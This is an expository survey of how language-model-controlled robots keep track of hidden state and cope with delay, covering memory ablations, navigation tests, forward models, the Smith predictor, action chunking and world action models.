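The line between internal and external state is even harder to draw for a language model, whose weights don't change during an episode. At each decision, the harness sends the model a record of what has happened, and the network computes its activations from that record or reloads ones that the provider has cached. If only the weights counted as internal, no such model could remember anything about the current scene. It is more useful to ask what carries information from one decision to the next, and what turns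 that information into a usable state. For example, a series of images of someone shuffling three cups is a record from which a model could infer a state, such as "the block is under the left cup".

*HeLM* (2026) describes a robot that stores such states as text. A vision-language model monitors the scene for events, updates a structured written memory and gives commands to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The memory lets the robot act differently in two situations that look the same.

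It seems reasonable to count a notes file as part of an agent's world representation if it passes the same tests as an activation. The file has to carry information about the scene, affect what the agent does, and stay accurate when things change or go out of view. Notes do worst on the last test. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts a static log with a physical belief, which "must change when the world changes".

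Notes can even contain a world model, if they include rules for what actions do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra described the mechanics of unfamiliar puzzle games as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed itself. But notes can leave out information. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning state between requests. The software also kept more of the conversation in the higher-scoring setup, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of preserving the reasoning state.

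To find out which store a robot depends on, researchers can add one or take one away.

### What Anthropic's models controlled

The most extensive study of this kind is *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. Its success rates are out of date, because all its models are older than GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at controlling robot arms, but the interventions are still informative.

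Berman and colleagues tested twelve models, including several versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models controlled simple simulated machines, a simulated four-legged robot and humanoid, a simulated arm, and a real four-legged Unitree Go2. There were four interfaces, which differ in what keeps track of the robot's body from moment to moment:

| Interface | What the model does | What tracks the body |
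|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses forces or movements at each step | The model, from new readings |
| Code | Writes a Python controller, which then runs | The program |
| Pretrained policy | Gives high-level commands, such as a walking speed | The policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Designs the training of a new policy | The new policy |

Models usually did better when they had less to track. With a Python controller, the best models kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, the length of the test. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. Given a pretrained walking policy, the models could steer the four-legged robot through simple mazes.

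To control the arm directly, the model wrote a movement for the hand, then received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. The 40 tasks were instructions such as "put the plate on the stove". Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed about 11 of its 200 trials. Newer models often reached the right object, and sometimes grasped it, before failing.

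The researchers then added a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement for the model to accept, adjust or replace. Every model did much better than it had under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further short of MolmoAct than two older Claude models did because it overrode good proposals too often.

Supervision helped more on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all. Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them, and a few other models had some success. The oldest Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on these tasks as on familiar ones, which suggests that they weren't evaluating the proposals.

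MolmoAct probably did most of the tracking on the familiar tasks, so only the new tasks are evidence that a supervising model had its own estimate of where the hand should go.

Astra's results are better, but they depend on how it is combined with a vision-language-action model (VLA). *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on 20 RoboLab tasks, with three trials each. Astra succeeded in 90% of trials alone and 96.7% when it refined the VLA's proposals. When it could instead hand control to the VLA, success fell to 58.3%, because Astra delegated most of the work even when the VLA was unreliable.

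### Finding the way back

Anthropic's navigation tests give the clearest evidence about memory. The model steered the simulated four-legged robot by setting its forward, sideways and turning speeds, and received an image from a forward-facing camera from time to time. The walking policy kept the robot upright but had no record of where it was in the room. Three of the eleven tasks tested whether the model did:

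- In one, the robot followed coloured markers along a winding path. The markers then vanished, and it had to return to its starting point.
- In another, it explored a walled arena with several areas, and the model then answered questions about the layout from memory.
- In the third, the model received a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera images, and had to write the whole sequence of commands before the robot moved.

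For the robot to return home, the model has to add up its movements. If the robot walks a distance d in direction θ, its estimated position changes from (x, y) to (x + d cos θ, y + d sin θ), and each turn changes θ. Home is then the direction from (x, y) back to (0, 0). This takes only three numbers and no map, but errors in θ can cause large errors in position. Suppose the robot makes six left turns and each falls 5° short of the command. The estimated heading is then wrong by 30°, and a ten-metre walk ends about 5.2 metres from the estimated position.

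Berman and colleagues found that models could complete simple navigation tasks but reliably failed when a task required tracking positions for a long time or planning without feedback. The best overall score was 54 out of 100. In another task, invisible walls blocked the way to a visible goal, so the model had to remember where the robot had been stopped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% and its successor scored 3%. The blind maze robot that Feng and colleagues trained remembered blocked branches well while storing only 32 numbers, so a lack of storage is unlikely to explain the models' failures.

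Models generally struggled to plan the L-shaped route in one go, but practice runs helped. Mythos Preview did well after one example. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials after 20 practice runs. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence of commands and weren't general planners. A model that could predict how far each command would move the robot should have been able to use that knowledge on the longer course, although small errors would also add up over more commands.

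The real robot was also tested informally on walking one loop around an office hallway using only its camera. Every model failed with every harness the researchers tried. Some models missed the opening to the next corridor. Others acted as if the robot had already gone round the corner when it hadn't, turned again, and often ended up walking the wrong way. This second error could begin as a failure of vision even though it looks like a failure of memory, because a model that misjudges a turn will store the wrong position even if its memory works.

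Looking again doesn't always correct such errors. In a separate test, the robot started with its back to a table marked with a large X and had to find it. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. The reflection looked like a table in the current image, and the model could have suspected otherwise only from a record of where the robot was facing.

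### The compass and the cursor

Berman and colleagues then supplied some of the missing information. Their "compass", a line of text accompanying each image, gave the robot's heading in degrees and improved the navigation score for every model and setting they tested. A coloured depth overlay and a crosshair in the centre of the image made little difference.

A forward-facing image doesn't show the robot's absolute heading, θ, unless it contains a familiar landmark, so without the compass the model has to keep track of θ itself. The simplest reading is that the models didn't do this well. But the compass also provides a new measurement, which corrects the error that builds up when the robot turns less than the model commanded. Even a model that tracked its commands perfectly would make that error. Compass readings may also make the history more useful, since a model can look up which way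 the robot was facing when it left a room.

A further control could separate these explanations. The harness could add up the turns the models had commanded and display the total, which they could already calculate from their history. If the total helped as much as the compass, the models had the information and weren't using it. If it didn't help, they needed the compass measurement.

A camera behind and above the robot had a more mixed effect, raising Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8 but lowering Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The gains came mainly in tasks where the robot had to track its position. This view shows the robot among its surroundings, so the model can see some of what it would otherwise have to remember.

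The most useful aid for the arm was a cursor, a small red X that the model could move over the image from the gripper's camera to get the name and distance of whatever was under it. Every model improved greatly with the cursor. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%, or from about 3 to 16 of 50 trials.

The cursor gives information only about the present scene, so this intervention doesn't involve memory. The result suggests that the models lacked an accurate estimate of where things were, or had one in a form they couldn't use. A depth map shows distances and an overlay of labels shows names, but neither helped much by itself. A number may have been easier for the models to use than the depth map's colours. But the cursor also gave the name and distance together, and it came with the view from the gripper's camera. If the other runs lacked that view, it could explain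 some of the gain. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, removing the view reduced Astra's success from 65% to 30%.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well Astra judges positions by asking it where objects were and comparing its answers with the true coordinates. With the best images and the most reasoning, its answers were off by 9.1 cm on average and were within 5 cm only 28% of the time. Their gripper opens to about 8.5 cm, so it would usually miss an object if sent straight to the position Astra gave. Yet with the same images and reasoning, Astra completed 83% of the tasks.

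New images during the approach probably corrected the error in Astra's first estimate of the object's position. If so, Astra's high score on RoboLab depends on something close to what Brooks recommended. A rough estimate is enough to bring the hand near the object, and Astra then gets the details from the scene. This weakens the case that Astra needs an accurate internal estimate from the start to succeed on rigid objects, though it still has to turn each new image into a correction in the right direction.

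### Deleting the history

If a model keeps a detailed account of the scene over a whole episode, deleting most of its history should make it perform worse. Berman and colleagues did this in the 40 arm tasks, keeping only the first 10 turns and the latest 6 or 12. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. Some models improved, perhaps because a long history confused them.

The researchers conclude that the models rely much more on the recent past than on an understanding built up over the episode. That is plausible for these tasks, but the tasks require little else. The plate and the stove are usually in view, and the first ten turns include the original scene. Success under direct control was also at most 5.5%, so it had little room to fall, and a VLA that reacts to current images would be unaffected by the missing history.

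A test in October seemed to give the opposite result. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, removed parts of the harness through which GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot on the benchmark RoboColiseum. They ran each task or layout once per condition:

| Removed from the harness | Successes before | Successes after | Average decisions before | Average decisions after |
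|---|---|---|---|---|
| All history | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 27.5 | 66.5 |
| Reports of how actual movements differed from commands | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16.7 | 35.6 |
| Depth readings | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16.7 | 21.0 |
| Gripper dimensions and advice on contact | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16.7 | 51.6 |

The history test used four layouts of a task in which the robot puts a block in a box. Without history, Astra still received current images, depth readings and reports on its last movement. It picked up the block every time, but in two layouts it then repeated the same unsuccessful movements when trying to put it in the box.

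With only four layouts, the difference could be due to chance. If removing history had no effect and two of the eight runs were bound to fail, both failures would fall in the no-history group 21% of the time. The number of failures is weaker evidence than the way Astra failed. It repeated a failed movement, as one would expect from an agent with no record of having tried it.

That detail also helps to reconcile the two studies. Berman and colleagues always left the latest turns in place, so their models still had a record of what they had just attempted. Huang and colleagues removed those turns as well. Both results fit the idea that a model needs a short record of recent attempts and can do without most of what came before. When Berman and colleagues removed the first turn, their models stopped following basic conventions and went round in loops, much like Astra's repetition. But the studies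 also used different models and tasks, so this explanation isn't certain.

Other tests suggest that a written record of decisions is more useful than old images. When Wu and colleagues removed past images from Astra's history, its success on RoboLab stayed about the same. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), a robot agent with access to recent text and a record of progress succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with no past images and 12 of 18 with four rounds of them. *TARSphere* (2026) found that removing the text history lowered the average success of an agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash from 45.8% to 36.1%. The differences are small, but they make sense if most of the objects are in view. A new picture of a visible cup is more useful than an old one, but it doesn't show that an earlier grasp from the left slipped.

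### When the current image isn't enough

The history matters much more when a task hides something. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME, a simulated benchmark of 16 such tasks. The harness kept the whole episode in the model's context, including Astra's own description of each step. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes, compared with 60.8% for the best policy on the public leaderboard. In two of the tasks, containers cover coloured cubes and then change places. Astra lifted the right containers in the right order in 96% of episodes of one task and 98% of the other.

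No policy that uses only the current image could do this, so Astra must have used the record. The record alone isn't enough either. In a related test, where ready-made skills carried out the movements, the researchers supplied an image every 0.15 seconds instead of every 1.5 seconds. On five tasks with brief events, Astra's successes rose from 159 to 239 out of 250. The older model GPT-4o received the same extra images, but its successes rose only from 32 to 37.

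The harness stored the information in images outside both networks, but the networks differed in what they could work out from those images. This is good evidence that Astra computes a representation of the hidden cubes from the stored images. Jedlicki and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism. Astra might follow the cubes through the images each time, or it might write "the green cube is now on the right" once and read that afterwards.

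Learned robot policies can also keep such a record. In *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026), a person covers a red block with one of three identical cups, moving all three so that the last image doesn't show which cup hides the block. A world action model without history chose the right cup in 6 of 20 trials, about what guessing would give. With the full history, it succeeded in all 20.

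Not every test with hidden objects measures memory. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) showed five robot policies a ball, then dropped two mugs so that one covered it, and asked the policies to lift that mug. None succeeded in more than 0.3% of trials, which the researchers attribute to a lack of observation history. But a policy that lifted a mug at random would be right half the time, so scores near zero mean that the policies hardly ever lifted a mug properly. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether they remembered the ball.

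### Changing something out of view

A better way to separate the explanations is to change something the camera no longer shows and check whether the agent's next action takes the change into account. As with the emptied shelf, the test is fair only if the agent has some way to know about the change. It must either see the change before the object is hidden, find evidence of it later, or have enough information to predict it.

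RoboMME's moving containers are an example of the first. A stricter design would use pairs of episodes with different histories that end with the same image, as Feng and colleagues did in their maze. Jedlicki and colleagues propose such pairs for Astra.

Several studies have tried the second version, though not with robot arms. In *Theory of Space* (2026), an agent explores a simulated space, the researchers move some objects, and the agent has to find out what changed. Agents tended to keep placing objects near their old positions, and did so more when working from images than from text. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes the same problem in a text-based household simulator. Both papers call it belief inertia. The researchers in the second study collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored a new observation, and found that its probed belief moved only slightly towards the truth.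 Because they selected the cases for this failure, the sample doesn't show how common it is. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) mentions a navigation benchmark, EvoNav-Bench, in which hidden changes make stored evidence out of date.

These errors are evidence of stored state, because an agent that relied only on the current image would have no outdated belief to act on. They also show how stored state can be worse than none, which may support Brooks's argument against internal models.

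The third version tests for a world model. Suppose a ball rolls at 10 cm per second behind a screen 40 cm wide. No image or note shows where the ball is two seconds later, and to catch it, a robot has to move its hand to the far edge before the ball appears. Training a network to predict video doesn't guarantee that it can keep track of a hidden object. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested the predictor from V-JEPA 2's pretraining on scenes in which an object disappears from view. In all three sizes of the model, the estimated probability that the object was still there fell below chance within about half a second, and in one it fell from 0.92 to 0.00. The encoder still registered the object when it had access to the hidden region. The paper didn't test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans robot movements.

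Prediction can also take place outside the main model. *Beyond the Remembered World* (2026) gives a frozen vision-language model a set of tools. One tool stores the probability that an object is in each of several places, and another predicts how those probabilities will have changed by the time the robot arrives. In simplified form, b(t + Δt) = b(t)K(Δt), where b is the list of probabilities and K(Δt) gives the chance that the object moves from one place to another in time Δt. If a mug is certainly on a desk now and has a 30% chance of reaching the sink within an hour, the forecast for an hour later is 70% desk and 30% sink. The agent as a whole has a world model, but it is outside the language model, which uses it as a tool.

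A correct action after a hidden change shows that the agent has the state somewhere, but not where. To find out, researchers can have the harness remove one record at a time, such as the old images or the model's descriptions, and rebuild each request from what remains, so that the removed record doesn't persist in a chained conversation. The harness can also change a record. If a note says that the cup is in the left cupboard, researchers can change "left" to "right" without changing the images. If the robot then opens the right-hand cupboard, it relies on the note, and if it still opens the left-hand one, it has worked out the answer from the images. Researchers make the same kind of edit to the activations of open networks, but this one doesn't require access to Astra's weights.

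## How delay decides when a robot must predict

When a ball rolls behind a screen, a robot's cameras no longer show where it is. Delay has a similar effect on the whole scene, because an action can't account for anything that happens after the image it is based on. This matters more when the scene changes a lot before the robot acts. Brooks wanted robots to sense the world often enough to do without a complete model of it, and for simple systems one can calculate roughly how often is enough.

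### A pole, a conveyor belt and a block

Suppose a robot has to balance an inverted pendulum, a light pole one metre long with a weight at the top and a hinge at the bottom. The further the pole leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. For small angles, the lean θ follows

θ̈ = (g/L) · θ

where g is 9.81 m/s², L is the length and θ̈ is the acceleration of the lean. A growing lean therefore increases as e^(λt), where λ = √(g/L), or about 3.13 per second. Without a correction, a small error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.32 seconds.

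The table compares this with an object on a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm per second and with a block at rest on a table:

| Delay | Growth of the pole's lean | Movement of the object on the belt | Movement of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 milliseconds | 1.04 times | 0.12 cm | None |
| 190 milliseconds | 1.8 times | 1.9 cm | None |
| 2.5 seconds | 2,500 times | 25 cm | None |

Berman and colleagues estimate that a model would need to run at about 83 Hz, a delay of 12 milliseconds, to control the joints of a humanoid or four-legged robot in real time. One run of a large robot policy can take about 190 milliseconds. The language models that Berman and colleagues tested made only 0.2 to 0.4 decisions per second without extended reasoning, so even the fastest took 2.5 seconds per decision. To keep the pole within 10° for that long without a correction, a robot would have to start with an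 error of less than about 0.004°.

With the block, a delay only makes the task take longer. This is also roughly true of a robot arm whose servos hold it still between commands. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while a model computed the next command for a legged robot, but they let the simulator keep running in the arm tests.

A reactive controller can balance the pole if the delay is short enough. Suppose it pushes back in proportion to the lean and the speed in its latest measurement. By a standard result in control theory, this can work only if the delay is shorter than √(2L/g), however strong the pushes are. The limit is 0.45 seconds for the one-metre pole but only 0.14 seconds for a pole 10 cm long. With a delay of 0.19 seconds, a robot could balance the long pole by reacting, but not the short one. For the same reason, a person can balance a broom on one palm more easily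 than a pencil.

### Forward models and the Smith predictor

A robot can compensate for a longer delay with a forward model, which estimates what the state will be when the next action takes effect. If the latest measurement describes time t and the action will start at t + τ, the estimate is

x̂(t + τ) = F(x(t), u)

where x is the state, u stands for the commands that will act during the delay, and F is the model. The controller then reacts to the estimate as if it were a current measurement. After a delay of 190 milliseconds, for instance, it would treat a growing lean of 1° as 1.8°, less the effect of any corrections already on their way.

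Engineers have used this idea since at least 1957, when Otto Smith published a design now called the Smith predictor. A shower with a long pipe shows why it helps. Suppose the water is at 30°C, the target is 38°C, and a change at the tap takes ten seconds to reach the shower head. A person who turns the tap up by 8°C feels no change at first and may turn it up again, in which case the water eventually reaches 46°C. A Smith predictor avoids this by acting on

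ŷ(t) + [y(t) − ŷ(t − τ)]

where y is the measured temperature and ŷ is the temperature that a model predicts for a shower with no delay. The first term already includes the extra 8°C, so the controller doesn't ask for it twice. The term in brackets corrects the model by comparing its earlier prediction with the water that has now arrived.

Smith's original design doesn't work for a falling pole, because any small difference between the model and the real pole keeps growing. Engineers instead restart the prediction from each new measurement, but the measurement also contains an error, which grows at the same rate as the lean. If the robot can measure the pole to within 0.1° and can tolerate an error of 10°, a perfect model is useful for at most

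ln(10/0.1)/λ ≈ 1.5 seconds

A sensor ten times as accurate would add only 0.7 seconds.

With these figures, a robot can balance the one-metre pole by reacting if its delay is below 0.45 seconds, and needs some kind of prediction if the delay is between 0.45 and about 1.5 seconds. Beyond that, even a perfect model isn't enough, and the robot needs a faster controller. A language model that takes 2.5 seconds per decision is in this last range. Delay matters much less for the object on the belt, because the robot can multiply the object's speed by the delay and reach for the point where it will be.

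### When a fielder should stop watching the ball

People face the same problem. A baseball outfielder, for example, takes about 200 milliseconds to react. Many neuroscientists think the nervous system uses forward models to compensate for this delay. There is evidence that people anticipate where a bouncing tennis ball will hit the floor, and that they use some internal model of gravity to time a catch.

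*Characterizing the Temporal Dynamics of Information in Visually Guided Predictive Control* (2018) describes an experiment in which people tried to intercept a virtual ball that disappeared for 500 milliseconds during its flight. A recurrent neural network could reproduce their movements from information available before the ball disappeared. This suggests that the earlier information was enough to guide people through the gap, but it is weaker evidence that they used a forward model, because the network produced the movements directly and may not have calculated where the ball was.

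A fielder can catch a ball without predicting its path by running so that the tangent of its elevation angle rises steadily, but the ball must stay in view. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) studied when a fielder should follow such a rule and when to predict instead. They simulated a fielder who chose where to run and where to look, balancing the chance of a catch against effort. The fielder ran more slowly backwards than forwards and saw the ball less accurately away from the centre of view.

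When the ball flew for three seconds and landed about 6 metres from where the fielder started, the best strategy was to watch it throughout. The fielder's run then matched the steady-tangent rule and three other rules that psychologists had proposed. When the fielder had to cover about 14 metres in the same time, running backwards was too slow, so the best strategy was to turn away from the ball, run forwards at full speed and look back later. This strategy depended on predicting where the ball would be.

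The researchers then varied the fielder's reaction time and how predictable the ball's flight was. With a short reaction time, the fielder turned towards the ball early and kept watching it. When the reaction time was longer relative to the duration of the flight, and the flight was predictable, the fielder instead ran straight to the predicted landing point. If the flight was less predictable, the fielder looked back several times. If the reaction time was long and the flight was unpredictable, the fielder missed the ball.

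The need to predict therefore depends on the ratio of the delay to the length of the task. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is only 7% of the flight of a three-second fly ball, but half the flight of a pitch that reaches the catcher in 0.4 seconds. Belousov and colleagues suggest that the outfielder can rely on watching the ball, while the catcher may have to rely on prediction.

The simulated fielder planned with an internal model in every case, even when its run looked like a simple reaction. So the study identifies when reacting is as good as predicting, but we can't tell from a run that fits the rule whether a person or robot is reacting or predicting.

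### Moving while the next action is being computed

VLAs are much faster than general-purpose language models, but usually still too slow to compute each action separately. Williams reports that the largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three commands per second, running on four chips outside the robot. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) report in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* that the newer π0.5 took 76 milliseconds to compute its output, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds for the network connection, while the robot needed a new action every 20 milliseconds.

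An action chunk gives the robot a series of actions to execute between model outputs. Usually, π0.5 outputs a chunk of 50 actions, and the robot executes the first 25, then pauses while the model computes the next chunk. The pauses waste time and make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

Alternatively, the robot can compute the next chunk of actions while it executes the current one, but the two chunks may be incompatible. For example, the old chunk might move the hand over an obstacle and the new one might move it underneath. Switching midway would jerk the arm, and averaging the two could drive the hand into the obstacle.

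Black and colleagues solved this with a method they call real-time chunking. If the computation takes six steps, the robot will have executed the next six actions of the old chunk before the new chunk is ready. The method therefore fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match those. It then generates the rest in a way that continues smoothly from them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. With a chunk of 50 actions and a new chunk every 25:

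- Actions 1 to 6 stay the same as in the old chunk.
- Actions 7 to 25 stay close to the old chunk at first, then have more and more freedom to change.
- Actions 26 to 50 are new.

The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding a shirt. They added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to simulate a larger model or a distant server. With real-time chunking, the robot completed the tasks just as quickly despite the added delay, but when it paused between chunks, it became slower as the delay increased. Two versions of the averaging method made the arms shake so much that they triggered the robot's safety stop.

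The policy handled delay well in these tests, but most of the tasks were forgiving. Cables and shirts stay still until the robot moves them, and the robot could retry every task except lighting the candle. The fixed actions specify the arms' next movements, but they contain no information about a person who reaches for the same shirt. To act well in that case, the policy would need to have learned from its demonstrations how such a scene usually develops. In this sense, a chunk can contain an implicit prediction even if the network never outputs a future state.

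The team also tested the methods on 12 faster simulated tasks of throwing, catching and balancing. The robots controlled forces directly, so they couldn't hold a position while they waited. Real-time chunking handled delay better than the other methods, and its lead grew as the delay increased.

The method raises π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) avoids this increase by preparing the policy for delay during training instead.

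GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo help separate the effect of committing to several movements from the effect of slow computation, because the simulator paused during every call. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra succeeded in 15.6% of trials when it chose one hand movement at a time and 11.4% when it had to choose four at a time. When it could decide between one and four, it succeeded in 20.0% and used fewer than half as many tokens as when it chose one at a time. Astra may therefore have some ability to judge when the next few movements are predictable enough to make without looking.

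### A slow model above a fast one

Layered control avoids the delay instead of compensating for it. A slow model chooses what the robot should do, and a fast controller keeps it stable in the meantime. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* describes such a system for a simulated humanoid:

| Layer | What it chooses | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Walking speed and turning rate, or targets for the pelvis and wrists | After each call to the model |
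| Trained whole-body controller | Coordinated movements of the body | 50 per second |
| Joint control | Forces at the joints | 500 per second |

At 50 updates per second, a one-metre pole's lean would grow by only about 6% between updates, so the whole-body controller could correct it by reacting. This makes the slow model's problem much more like that of the block. If the slow model sends a command to stand still, the robot should still be standing when the next command arrives, even a minute later.

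The same arrangement works on a real robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra controlled a Unitree G1 humanoid through existing controllers for its legs and arms, without a robot policy trained for the task. In all three trials, the robot turned, walked to a target and stopped. Astra spent about 90% of each run computing, and a single manipulation trial took over an hour.

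Some commands are unsafe to hold for that long. A robot walking at half a metre per second covers 2.5 metres in five seconds, so a command to walk needs a time limit, or a fast layer that can stop the robot if something blocks its way. The slow model still has to choose commands that will be right for the whole interval. For example, good balance won't help the robot choose a different route when a person is about to step into its path.

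Black and colleagues point out another limit of layering. In VLAs with a slow part and a fast part, the fast part has to stay small, even though it controls the details of the movement. This may be a serious restriction for tasks such as turning an object in the fingers, which depend mostly on those details.

### What pausing the simulator hides

In the Galbot Team's obstacle-course test, each call to Astra took about 40 seconds and produced an average of 0.12 seconds of movement, so Astra was more than 300 times too slow to keep up with the movement. The specialized planner that completed the same course took about 0.08 seconds per call, which would be fast enough if each call produced 0.12 seconds of movement.

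The simulator paused its physics during each call, so every new movement began from the state Astra had just observed, and Astra never had to predict what would happen while it was computing. Success in a paused simulator is therefore no evidence that a model can compensate for its own delay. If the simulator had kept running, an object moving at 10 cm per second would have travelled about four metres during an average call.

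Pausing also hides how long extra attempts take. On RoboDojo, the standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement per trial, while Astra's computation took an average of 55 minutes. Without the pause, any ongoing process, such as a pan heating up or a person walking past, would have had that long to change the scene.

But pausing does help to separate failures caused by slowness from other failures. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator because the models would otherwise have been too slow to succeed. Even with the pause, their models couldn't make the humanoid stand up and Astra never finished the obstacle course, so faster computation alone would not have fixed these failures.

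The usual figures for API latency are also averages. For two of Anthropic's models using extended reasoning, Berman and colleagues report that a decision typically took 15 to 60 seconds, but sometimes up to three minutes. A forward model for such a system would have to allow for a delay whose length isn't known in advance. Real-time chunking handles a milder form of this problem by planning for the longest of its recent delays.

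### A kitchen that keeps running

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* introduces a simulated one-bedroom apartment that keeps running while Astra computes, so the robot continues with its previous command, water runs and food cooks. Astra controlled a two-armed robot on wheels using only the robot's own sensors and cameras, with no demonstrations. The instructions stated only a need, such as making breakfast before the resident leaves.

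In the clearest failure caused by delay, a robot charred an egg. Astra watched the egg through the robot's head camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. That decision took eight seconds, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg had set. The rest of the delay presumably came from other decisions and from moving the arm to the control. The same decision would have been right in a simulator that paused while Astra made it.

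In another run, Astra left a tap running into a sink with a closed drain. It kept pushing the tap's handle instead of turning it, and the water overflowed onto the floor. The main problem was that Astra didn't understand the tap, but delay made the flooding worse. The simulator kept running while Astra computed, so water flowed even when the robot wasn't moving.

Slowness doesn't explain every failure. Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, then began carrying fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes, long enough to receive many new images. It seems to have lost track of the door, or not to have treated closing it as part of the task. The door was closed by the end, so a test that checked only the final state would have missed the mistake.

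The team describes only a few episodes, which show what can go wrong but not how often it does. A larger benchmark of this kind would be hard to run fairly, because scores would depend on the hardware and on how busy the model's servers were that day. Some benchmarks instead advance the clock by a fixed amount for each token the model generates, which is easier to repeat but doesn't match the delay a real robot would have.

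### What faster inference would change

A robot has to look ahead for at least as long as it takes to sense the scene, compute an action and carry it out far enough to have an effect:

time to look ahead = sensing + computing + acting

Faster inference shortens only the computing time. For a robot balancing a pole, this may be enough to remove the need for prediction, because the motors can respond almost at once and the robot can correct every small mistake. A language model would have to become more than 200 times as fast to reach 83 Hz, and the published forecasts of faster robots don't imply such a speedup. Playground reports that the best general-purpose model takes about 30 minutes for each of the hardest real-robot tasks it completes, and projects about three minutes within a year if progress continues at its recent pace. But that improvement would come entirely from failing less often,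 not from making each decision faster.

Even a robot that reacted instantly would have to turn off the heat before the egg was done, because a hot pan keeps cooking after the burner is off. Reacting quickly also helps little once a robot has let go of a cup over the edge of a shelf. A control loop running at 83 Hz can detect the fall within a few images, but the cup drops 5 cm in the first tenth of a second.

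In *Catch Planner* (2023), a ball-catching system makes decisions with a learned component that takes only one millisecond, but the system still predicts the ball's path. It fits an equation for a ball slowed by air resistance and updates the estimate with each new observation. The system needs this prediction because it takes time to reach the ball, however quickly it decides where to go.

A robot must predict when it has to commit to an action before the useful information arrives, or when it has to look away, as the fielder did to run at full speed. A slow body doesn't always make prediction necessary. A fielder who keeps the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising steadily takes several seconds to reach the ball, but can correct the run continuously. Faster inference wouldn't reveal what is behind a closed cupboard door.

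Training could also pre-tune a robot, in Kirsh's sense, to turn off the burner while the egg white is still slightly runny. This works if the pan, the heat and the robot's delay are always about the same. With a heavier pan, or a server that takes a minute to respond instead of eight seconds, the same reaction would come at the wrong time. The robot would then do better with a model that could account for the difference.

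## Whether predicting the future while acting improves action

If training can tune a robot in advance to turn off a burner early, a robot might learn from predicting the future during training and then act without predicting. Researchers can run a controlled test of this with world action models (WAMs) by keeping video prediction in training and removing it while the robot works. Several teams have done so since March 2026, and their results depend mostly on how much the test conditions differ from the training conditions.

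### Fast-WAM

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, started with a video generator of 5 billion parameters and attached an action network of 1 billion. During training, the combined model processes the current image, the future frames (with noise added) and the movements (also with noise added). An attention mask determines which of these can draw on which:

- The current image draws only on itself.
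- The future frames draw on the current image and on one another.
- The movements draw on the current image and on one another, but not on the future frames.

The model learns to predict both future frames and movements. The movements never depend on the future frames, so when the robot acts, the researchers can delete those frames without changing how the model computes the movements. Video prediction can therefore help the robot only by improving the network's weights during training.

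The researchers compared Fast-WAM with three other versions on two simulated benchmarks. RoboTwin has more than 50 tasks for a two-armed robot, and LIBERO has 40 tasks for a single arm.

| Version | Video prediction in training | Video prediction while acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes, together with the movements | 90.6% | 98.5% |
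| Video first | Yes | Yes, before the movements | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Predicting video while acting made little difference to average scores, but leaving video prediction out of training lowered scores by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. The version trained without video prediction still started from the pretrained video generator, so the drop measures only the benefit of continuing to predict video while learning from robot demonstrations. The pretraining may have contributed much more.

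The results differ more on individual tasks than on average. In RoboTwin's randomized scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 97% of trials, while the two versions that predicted video did so in 50% and 57%. But Fast-WAM moved a stapler onto a pad in only 64% of trials, compared with 81% and 85% for the other two. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, but the tie on average doesn't rule out that prediction matters for some tasks.

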